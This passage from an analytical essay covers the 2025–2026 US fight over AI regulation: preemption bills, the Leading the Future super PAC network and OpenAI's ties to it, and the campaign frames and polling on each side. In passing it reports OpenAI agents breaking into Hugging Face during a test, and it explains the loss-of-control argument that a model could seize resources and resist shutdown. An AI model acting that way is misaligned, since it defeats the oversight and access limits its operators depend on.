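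Congress returned to the subject in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two sponsors' FRONTIER Act is narrower than Trump's order. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set conditions on what their own agencies buy.

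However, those three areas are most of what supporters of strong rules have won or asked for in the states. The November election weakened the case for giving them up, because Democrats will control the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new explanation of the bill, calling for "floor preemption". Federal law would then override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, whereas a federal ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress. Somebody would still have to decide which laws count as stricter, and developers could face different rules in different states, which they wanted a federal law to prevent.

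### Leading the Future

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, opponents of strong AI rules launched an organisation called Leading the Future to change who sat in Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman supported it, as did the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer.

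In their opening statement, they presented the network as a "counterforce" to "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI and create a patchwork of regulation. Supporters of strong rules had no comparable election fund at the time. The statement is a good example of the devil shift, although it also suited their fundraising.

The network consists mainly of these groups. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and the 2025 figure comes from HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

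| Body | Legal form | What it does | Documented money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects large gifts and passes money to the others | Raised $50.3 million in 2025 and $25 million in January–March 2026 |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Spends on Democratic races | $5 million from Leading the Future in January–March 2026 |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Spends on Republican races | $5 million from the same source in the same months |
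| American Mission Florida | State committee | Spends on Florida races | $3 million from the same source in the same months |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Runs issue advertising for federal rules | Donors undisclosed |

Separate party arms let the network tailor its messages to each party's voters. American Mission praised a "MAGA warrior" in Texas, while Think Big attacked a New York Democrat over immigration enforcement. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within a few months of its launch, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Marketing agencies working for it later offered to pay online creators for posts about Chinese AI. Another super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in the last weeks of the 2026 campaign. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe it as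 closely linked to Leading the Future.

### Raised or pledged?

The network announced much more money than its main committee received. It announced $100 million at its launch, then claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by April 2026 put the total for all its groups at more than $140 million. The main committee reported receiving $75.3 million through the end of March. Nearly all of that came from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, who gave about $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million.

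That leaves about $65 million unexplained. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in two halves. If the announcements counted the whole pledge, they included $25 million that never arrived. Some of the rest probably went to Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. The network also said it had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, almost $20 million more than its main committee had raised in all of 2025. Either other parts of the network held the difference or the number was wrong. Most reports repeated the word "raised", but NDTV Profit wrote after the election that the group had announced $140 million "committed", which fits the filings better.

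An inflated total helps a group that wants to frighten candidates, because candidates must decide how to vote on a bill long before they can see how much of the money is real. It may also hurt the group, since appeals by Carson and others suggest that Public First used the same figures to raise its own money, though nobody has measured this effect.

Where the money went is also partly hidden. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to an analysis by Sledge that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. A super PAC must name whoever it pays, but if it pays a new company that then pays the people who make and place the advertisements, the public filing may name only the company. The payments are documented, but the claim that this arrangement breaks federal disclosure rules is a watchdog group's allegation.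 Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A committee using this method first raises a very large sum and makes sure every candidate knows about it. It then picks a prominent critic and spends heavily to defeat them, as Fairshake did with $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. It supports friendly candidates in both parties so that it has allies whoever wins. Its advertisements focus on issues voters already care about and may never mention the industry that paid for them.

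Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a leading crypto sceptic, and its candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. This is weak evidence that the money decided those races, because a committee that wants a good record can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. But the threat of such spending can influence legislators even if the committee doesn't win every race. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the reporters that members of both parties were scared of a repeat. If a legislator drops an AI bill for that reason, the committee gets what it wanted without having to buy advertisements.

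The two organisations share people as well as a method. Vlasto has been a spokesman for Fairshake, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $23.8 million in 2025. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, "effectively created" Fairshake while he was at the crypto exchange Coinbase. Calvin is a party to the dispute, but a New Yorker profile also credits Lehane with organising the industry's super PAC. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, quotes both Calvin and the profile.

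Leading the Future faced less favourable conditions than Fairshake had. Crypto mattered to few voters in 2024, and nobody with comparable money opposed Fairshake. But the public had strong views about data centres and jobs, and Leading the Future provoked a rival, Public First, with money from inside the same industry. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for Public First. Brown, whose 2024 defeat was Fairshake's biggest victory, won back a Senate seat in November 2026, partly by campaigning on unease about data centres.

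### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta concentrated on the states. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to spend on state-level contests. Because Meta announced the funding itself, it is clear whose interests the committees serve. Congress has failed to override state AI laws, and Meta cannot count on it to do so, so it makes sense for the company to try to influence who writes them. Both sums are what Meta planned to give, not what the committees spent.

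Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), so its donors are harder to identify. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, supports it. The group planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. The leaders of Leading the Future instead judge candidates by their views on a national framework for AI. In principle, Leading the Future could support a Republican who wants such a framework but has crossed Trump, while Innovation Council Action could oppose the same candidate.

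### How closely is OpenAI tied to the network?

Critics of Leading the Future often call it OpenAI's super PAC, which OpenAI denies. The charge contains several claims, and the evidence for them varies considerably. Much of that evidence comes from Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's president is a chief donor | The Brockmans' $25 million | Documented; he and OpenAI call the gift personal |
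| Lehane helped to set up the network | OpenAI says he "was consulted" | Documented; he denies any current role |
| Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead it | Belief among people who work on AI policy | Inferred; neither organisation denied it when asked |
| OpenAI pays for Build American AI | Text messages from the group's director | Denied by both organisations |
| OpenAI has a say in what the network does | The same director's messages | Denied by both organisations |

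The most awkward evidence for OpenAI comes from text messages by Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI. On 3 May 2026 he told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given anything to Build American AI.

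Both denials about funding could be accurate despite Leamer's statement. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, so their money could have reached Build American AI without their donating to it directly, and Leamer may have called the donors by the names of their companies. He would still have contradicted the network's claim that donors have no part in its decisions. Public records would show a direct gift from OpenAI to the super PAC, but not one to Build American AI.

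The distinction may matter less in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional staff routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. This is one man's report, which Obsolete quotes approvingly, but it is plausible because a company's president is not an ordinary private donor. OpenAI could have made the separation more convincing by publicly opposing the network's campaigns while they were running. Lehane went no further than telling reporters that the company was not "so much into the tactics".

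Many OpenAI employees were unhappy about the super PAC, and some pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June the company said in a post that no outside political group spoke for it. In July a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which was trying to defeat candidates whom OpenAI's president was spending money to elect.

Brockman had already decided to stop donating. About ten days after the June post, he told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the network becoming "so much of a distraction", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, so many accounts date his change of mind to the autumn. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) gives the full sequence. Leading the Future had expected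 the second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but did not receive it in that quarter or the next.

NDTV Profit reported that Brockman withdrew because employees were angry after the network helped to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, but he withdrew before New York voted on 23 June. Staff pressure is still the most likely explanation, since Brockman suggested it in his own message, and Lovely (2026) titled his report *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. But he did not ask for his first $25 million back or disown the network's aims, and the phrase "at this time" leaves room for another gift. The $50 million that Leading the Future expected is different from the $50 million that the Brockmans spent on politics, half of which went to the network and half to Trump's super PAC. In October Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, also said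 through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

OpenAI changed its policy more than Brockman changed his donations. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane told reporters that the company supported two bipartisan bills requiring independent audits of AI laboratories, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In 2024, by contrast, the federal bills it endorsed put no safety duties on developers. OpenAI still prefers federal rules to state ones, and Leading the Future also says that it wants a national framework. "National rules" can therefore mean strict federal duties that allow even stricter state laws, or a light federal standard that replaces state laws. Trahan's proposal for a federal floor will force companies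 to say which they mean.

Meanwhile, OpenAI is one of several organisations supporting another campaign, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to start work in 2027 on local standards for data centres and to prevent moratoriums on building them.

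## How each side presents the problem, the remedy and its opponents

Campaigners on each side choose among several frames to suit their audience. A frame that persuaded computer scientists to sign a letter in 2023 may mean little to a parent in Iowa. The table sorts the main frames by the functions in Entman's definition and shows how campaigners describe the other side. Supporters of strong rules use the first four frames, and opponents use the other five.

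| Frame | Problem | Cause | Remedy | The other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could kill everyone | Competition between laboratories | Treat the risk as a global priority, or halt development | Reckless |
| Loss of control | AI systems pursue goals nobody intended | Builders who do not understand what they train | Testing, off switches, a ban on superintelligence | Not serious about the danger |
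| Unaccountable companies | A few firms make decisions for everyone | Concentrated wealth and weak laws | Liability and independent oversight | Big Tech and billionaires |
| Children, jobs and dignity | AI takes the place of people at work and at home | Firms that profit from automation and dependence | Child protection, labels, limits on AI companions | People who want to replace humans |
| Race with China | America could lose its economic and military lead | Rules that slow American developers | Light federal rules | People who would help China win |
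| Growth | Fear delays cures and higher wages | Regulators and pessimists | Free markets | Luddites and communists |
| Start-ups and open models | Compliance costs and liability crush small developers | Laws written with giants in mind | Rules on harmful uses, not on models | Allies of big incumbents |
| Patchwork | State laws conflict | State legislators | One national standard | Politicians who obstruct innovation |
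| Moral panic | People exaggerate the danger | Alarmists and the media | Wait for evidence of harm | People who fear the future |

### From extinction to familiar harms

The one-sentence statement of 2023 listed the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already spend heavily to prevent both, and most people accept that an unlikely disaster can justify precautions. The comparison therefore made preventing an unfamiliar risk look like an ordinary duty of government. But AI, unlike a pandemic, is a commercial product that particular companies decided to build, and the comparison could lead readers to think of it as a misfortune instead.

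The loss-of-control frame explains how the disaster would happen. Developers train advanced models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what goals a model has acquired. A model with unintended goals that was far more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. In the text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, MIRI concludes that such a system would act to "disempower and wipe out humanity", directly or as a side effect.

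MIRI accuses laboratories and researchers of carelessness more than greed, saying they are "not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way". In its account, whoever controls a superintelligence gains power only briefly before everyone loses, including the company that built it. This helps explain why campaigners could try to win executives over, as CAIS did when it collected their signatures.

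The fear of losing control of AI predates the campaigns. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by the computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, which examined 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found growing concern about loss of control alongside hopes for better health care. The fear's weakness as a campaign message is that loss of control has not happened.

By 2026 campaigners more often began with harms that had already occurred. In April several advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to reject support from Leading the Future. According to Axios, the organisations said Americans were worried about rising costs, harm to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Legislators can act on any of these concerns without having an opinion about superintelligence.

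### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The fullest statement of the newer frame is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a preamble and 33 principles that a coalition ratified in New Orleans in January and published on 4 March. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders among its supporters. ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode also signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who is closer to the present-harm critics. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and only FLI's name is on the preamble, so a union that signed has not necessarily adopted all of the language below.

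FLI begins by claiming that "humanity faces a fork in the road". This framing leaves only two options, so someone who wants rapid development with a few firm rules has to pick one.

It calls the bad path "a race to replace". The 2023 pause letter described laboratories racing each other, but here they are racing to replace people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles". FLI's original concern, that people could lose control over decisions, comes last in this series. A reader who already worries about AI replacing creators and counselors has some reason to take that concern seriously.

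Power would pass to "unaccountable institutions and their machines". A progressive can take "institutions" to mean corporations, while a conservative can take it to include the government.

The preamble's harshest description of opponents is that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. FLI adds two links, apparently as support, including one to an essay by Altman about humans merging with machines. Some people in Silicon Valley do hold such views, but FLI does not show how much they influence any company's decisions. In the announcement, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies went further and accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families", but he gave no evidence for the claim about the government. The claim about jobs is better supported, because OpenAI's charter describes its goal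 as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The Declaration includes much of the policy that follows from a fear of extinction, though it does not use the word. Only one of its 33 principles deals with superintelligence, a prohibition that closely follows the October 2025 statement. But another would forbid systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". A ban on autonomous self-improvement would stop leading laboratories from automating their own research, which several are trying to do.

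The principle on testing begins "Like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing". Most people know roughly how drug approval works, so the comparison makes testing sound normal. The tests are for suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and other known harms, whereas SB 1047's tests concerned weapons and cyberattacks.

Another principle is that AI should not have legal personhood and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". Read literally, this wording implies that a machine could deserve personhood, although a religious conservative may welcome the principle as a defence of human uniqueness.

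The Declaration leaves out China, so it does not answer the objection that a prohibition in one country would hand the technology to another. It names no regulator, threshold or deadline, and it does not mention state laws or preemption, though one principle says AI corporations should not be exempt from oversight. FLI also does not address costs. It wants to avoid monopolies that "imperil entrepreneurship", but independent review before development would burden a small firm more than Google. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. This vagueness was probably necessary to get both Bannon and a teachers' union to sign, but it makes the Declaration a poor guide to which bills they would both support.

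### From Andreessen's manifesto to a "national framework"

Andreessen (2023) opens *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with "We are being lied to." He then lists the supposed lies: that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, harms health, ruins the environment and corrupts children. He presents fear of technology as the problem.

He begins his case for technology by claiming that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. That estimate is an average for American business over about half a century, so it may not hold for AI companies.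 It also does not subtract any harm a technology does to third parties.

Andreessen answers the fear about jobs with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at everything, it is most productive to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other work to humans. He concludes that a free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The theory does imply that people would still have something useful to do, but not that the work would pay enough to live on.

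Andreessen's strongest moral claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A fair calculation would also include the lives AI might take, which supporters of strong rules count, and would need evidence that a particular rule would delay a particular cure. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than most specialised medical models cost.

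In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen writes that his side's enemies are "not bad people" but "bad ideas". He believes a 60-year campaign against technology has operated under many names, and he lists "existential risk" first, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The manifesto therefore treats MIRI and DAIR as parts of one campaign, although they agree on very little. Andreessen also attacks people, despite his distinction. He calls experts "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable" and attributes "resentment, bitterness, and rage" to those who hold the bad ideas.

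Fortune (2023) called Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" manifesto a defence of libertarian capitalism and "a tirade against collectivism, institutions, and risk management". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, objected to Andreessen's claim to speak for optimists. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he argued that optimism means working on the risks, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

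Andreessen and the Declaration oppose some of the same things. He opposes "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels", and FLI has principles against monopolies and regulatory capture. He even says the combination of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is". But he proposes no law, and he does not name China. The closest he comes is a reference to the "autocratic rivals" of liberal democracies.

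The super PAC that Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm later funded had to say what it wanted from Congress. At the launch of Leading the Future in 2025, its leaders promised to "make sure innovation wins", according to Albany CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that they would judge candidates by their commitment to a "national regulatory framework". It should create jobs for Americans, they said, and look after "the safety of users, families, and communities". Almost every phrase differs from the manifesto:

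- **"National"** contains most of the policy. It suggests that state laws would give way, without using the word "preemption".
- **"Regulatory framework"** turns regulation into something the network asks for. The statement does not specify any duty that the framework would impose on a developer.
- **"Creates American jobs"** answers a fear that Andreessen had called a lie. He credited technology and markets with creating jobs, while Moffatt and Vlasto credit the framework.
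- **"The safety of users, families, and communities"** borrows the other side's vocabulary. FLI's preamble promises to "strengthen families and communities", and "trust and safety" was on Andreessen's list.

Moffatt and Vlasto left out abundance, acceleration and the list of enemies, and did not say who would enforce the framework or who would be liable when something went wrong. Their description of their opponents also became vaguer. In May, when the network endorsed three Democrats, Vlasto praised policymakers who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). All three had called for AI regulation. A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned of "extreme ideological gatekeepers", the Los Angeles Times reported.

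The network's aims had changed much less than its tone. In its launch press release, quoted in Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A candidate in 2026 could still satisfy it by supporting a federal law that replaced state rules with very little regulation.

### The charge of moral panic

Andreessen's manifesto is one version of an older argument about "technopanics", or moral panics over new technology. The policy analyst Adam Thierer helped to popularise the word in a 2013 law review article. Proponents of the argument point out that novels, comic books, video games and the internet all caused alarm, that most of it turned out to be exaggerated, and that people adapted. They see fear of AI as similar, so they think legislators should wait for evidence of harm and then regulate whatever use caused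 it.

Andreessen traces public fear to the myth of Prometheus and its modern versions, including *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes strong rules, made a milder version of the argument when the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. The group's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praised Trump for addressing "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones" and welcomed a move away from "those who fear the future". Other opponents also say that rich donors manufactured the fear, and speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

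Nuclear power is the best example for this argument. Andreessen claims that its opponents invented the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act against serious dangers before the proof is complete. Historians more often trace the principle to West German laws on air pollution and the environment in the 1970s. But his broader point, that excessive caution can be deadly, has force even if his history is wrong. Public fear helped to slow the building of reactors, and air pollution from the coal plants that ran instead killed many people.

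A list of false alarms, however, leaves out the warnings that were right, such as the early ones about asbestos and leaded petrol. Governments that waited for more evidence in those cases let many people come to harm. Other warnings look exaggerated now partly because governments acted on them, for example by phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bengio and Hinton are also unusual among alarmists because they helped develop the technology they warn about. Their expertise helps them understand better how the systems work, though not necessarily how society will respond.

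The disagreement is mostly about irreversible harm. Waiting and correcting mistakes later is reasonable if people survive them, but supporters of strong rules point out that nobody can correct an extinction. Opponents reply that anyone can imagine an irreversible disaster, so this reasoning would justify stopping almost anything unless somebody first shows that the disaster is likely. Each side wants the other to bear the burden of proof, and a list of past scares can't settle which side should.

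The Trump administration has been more conciliatory than Andreessen. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) acknowledges that "some Americans feel uncertain" about how AI will affect matters such as their children's wellbeing and electricity bills. Supporters of strong rules cite this public anxiety as a reason for states to act, but the White House cites it as a reason for "strong Federal leadership", with Congress acting in the states' place.

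### Do state laws slow innovation?

People who make the patchwork argument usually cite the number of bills. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, a group that favours light regulation, wrote that state lawmakers had weakened American competitiveness by introducing "thousands of AI-related bills". Alliance for the Future warned of "fifty distinct and contradictory" policies.

These counts exaggerate the problem, because most bills fail. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that all 50 states considered AI bills in 2025, but 38 states adopted about 100 measures in total. Many of those measures concerned deepfakes or government agencies and imposed no duties on model developers.

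The mechanism behind the complaint is nevertheless plausible. A company that must learn 20 definitions of "high-risk AI" and file 20 different reports has to pay lawyers for each. These costs are mostly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue.

Supporters answer that the laws on frontier models spare small companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York revised its frontier law, the RAISE Act, to follow SB 53 closely. The companies those laws cover can easily afford to comply with both. But a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants may have to follow different rules on discrimination and notice in several states, and those rules have no comparably high revenue threshold to protect it. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger against laws on the use of AI than against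 the frontier safety laws that most divide the two coalitions.

There is almost no direct evidence about the effects of frontier AI laws because they are so new. The companies that SB 53 covers have kept releasing models since it took effect in January 2026, but a law that mainly requires disclosure was unlikely to stop them. Opponents often cite Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a warning. In a 2022 study, the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. This is good evidence that broad rules can deter small developers, but poor evidence that a single standard would solve the problem, since the GDPR was itself a single standard for the whole European Union.

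Opponents of strong regulation also argue that a duty to prevent misuse is harder to meet for developers of open models. These developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can then copy and modify the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. If large companies stopped publishing weights, start-ups and academics who build on free models would lose a source of them. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this argument because, according to the Los Angeles Times, it has billions of dollars invested in young AI companies.

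Supporters of strong rules, by contrast, argue that developers should test a model thoroughly before publishing it because nobody can recall it afterward. They also note that SB 1047 required an off switch only for models under the developer's direct control. That limit did not remove the worry about liability, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can observe what developers would have done.

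### Does China's progress count against safety rules?

Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz argued in CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* that AI could bring growth and jobs, but that "this is also a race with China" and America could lose its economic strength and national security if it adopts the wrong policies.

Competition with China counts against a safety law only if the law would slow American developers enough for Chinese developers to catch up or pull ahead. The lead must also bring a lasting advantage that is worth more than the protection America would give up by rejecting the law. Campaigners who make this argument usually assert that the law would slow developers and that the lead matters. They rarely estimate how many days a law like SB 53 would delay a developer, although the argument depends on that number.

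Opponents of strong regulation have evidence that the race with China is close. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best, and a narrow gap makes any delay more serious. But DeepSeek caught up while American developers had almost no binding safety duties, so the lack of such duties did not keep China behind. Chips, talent and published research probably matter more than safety rules. China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since August 2023, although its rules are largely about political control of content.

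Some supporters of strong regulation accept the race with China and want to win it with export controls on chips, the theme of Public First Action's advertisement for Senator Ricketts. Such controls could slow Chinese developers without relaxing any safety rule at home. MIRI and other advocates of a halt reject the race, arguing that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it does not matter which country builds it first. Their argument will persuade only people who already accept the danger, and a halt requires an agreement that China would have to keep.

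Governments outside the United States use similar language. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compared official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and as a reason for the state to lead. Each government can then point to another's ambitions as proof that it must hurry.

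### Advertisements about something else

Many of the industry's election advertisements do not mention China, state laws or AI. Leading the Future took this approach from Fairshake and, according to the Los Angeles Times, picked subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration. Its Republican arm spent nearly $750,000 on advertisements promising that Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress in Texas, would "fight for Texas families, lowering everyday costs".

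In New York, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $1.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wanted stricter AI safety rules. It attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a contractor for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and told voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and has supported Trump's border policy, has donated to Leading the Future.

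Leading the Future has good reasons to avoid talking about AI regulation. A Pew Research Center survey found that 58% of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, so telling voters that Bores wanted to regulate it might have won him votes. Bores said the network's openness about its motive had been "nothing but a benefit so far". The network also gains more from a grateful member of Congress than from a viewer who has changed their mind about AI. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, said the group was "trying to be helpful in a campaign rather than talking about their own issue".

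Supporters of strong rules have also moved away from their founders' main concern, but usually not as far. Public First Action's first advertisements were about children's online safety and chips. In early 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign budgeted at up to $8 million. Hardin writes that it was meant to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all had Senate elections that year. As a charity, FLI could not tell people how to vote, but its choice of states suggests that it wanted candidates to notice.

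Supporters of regulation have different reasons. Public opinion already favours regulation, so they can mention AI without much risk, but few people vote on the danger of extinction. Harm to children is easier to picture and has victims who can testify. Focusing on it also brings in allies such as churches, unions and parents' groups, and makes it harder to call supporters "doomers".

Both choices carry a risk. A coalition that campaigns on children may win laws about chatbots, after which legislators think they have dealt with AI. A super PAC that helps a candidate by talking about living costs leaves the candidate with no public commitment on AI to honour.

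### How well do the messages work?

The most direct public comparison of the two sides' messages is a poll by the Future of Life Institute, itself a party to the dispute. *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Given two visions of AI, 80% preferred the one in which humans stay in charge and companies are accountable, and 10% preferred the one in which AI moves fast and markets decide what works. The first vision was the choice of 89% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who voted for Donald Trump.

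The wording made this result likely. The first vision also included protection for children, strong privacy rights and limits on concentrated power. The second avoided "heavy rules" and left safety mainly to engineering and real-world testing, but did not mention cures, jobs or China, the opponents' main arguments. Many respondents who chose the first vision could also have agreed with Leading the Future's April statement about jobs, families and a national framework.

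FLI gave a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a simple random sample of the same size. Weighting, including for performance on attention checks, accounts for the difference and made the sample about as informative as a random sample of 435 people. An 80–10 result would still show a clear majority with a much larger sampling error, so the wording is the bigger problem.

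When asked about individual principles, 69% of respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists thought it safe and the public supported it, and 9% disagreed. This was the lowest agreement FLI reported for any principle. By comparison, 83% agreed with an off switch for powerful systems and 77% with protecting children from exploitation. A campaign that wanted the widest support would therefore combine the prohibition with more popular demands, as the Declaration does.

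Everyone in the poll saw both visions, so it was not an experiment. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to randomly show people an extinction message, a child-safety message, a China message or none, and then compare their support for the same bill. They would also need to show some people competing messages together, as voters see them in a campaign. Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but those experiments did not compare the coalitions' slogans. Well-funded campaigns usually test their advertisements in private, and neither network seems to have published such results.

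## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Researchers have publicly tested one claim about these messages: that warnings of extinction distract people and governments from harms AI already causes. Present-harm critics have made the claim since the days after the pause letter, and it is one of their main reasons for staying out of campaigns whose policies they often support. Versions differ, but most fit this outline:

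1. Warnings of extinction make AI seem enormously powerful, which raises the industry's standing and attracts investment.
2. They give executives and engineers the floor, because these people appear to be the only ones who understand the danger.
3. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited, so what extinction receives comes partly from discrimination, labour conditions and surveillance.
4. Therefore warnings of extinction leave people less protected from the harms AI causes now.

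The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Someone could accept the first two, and dislike extinction talk for flattering the industry, without believing that it leaves the victims of a biased algorithm any worse off.

### Who makes the argument

In a statement on 31 March 2023, DAIR (2023) called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". The statement's writers had also written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They said the pause letter ignored three harms: worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They wanted a law requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products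 generate.

The first two premises appear most clearly in Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors offered an explanation for the third premise, arguing that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

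In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies deliberately use talk of extinction to distract from present harms. He compares them with tobacco companies, which asked for ever more research into a known harm, but says AI executives instead "shift attention towards potential threats". In his view, this made discrimination and deepfakes seem minor while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the Act.

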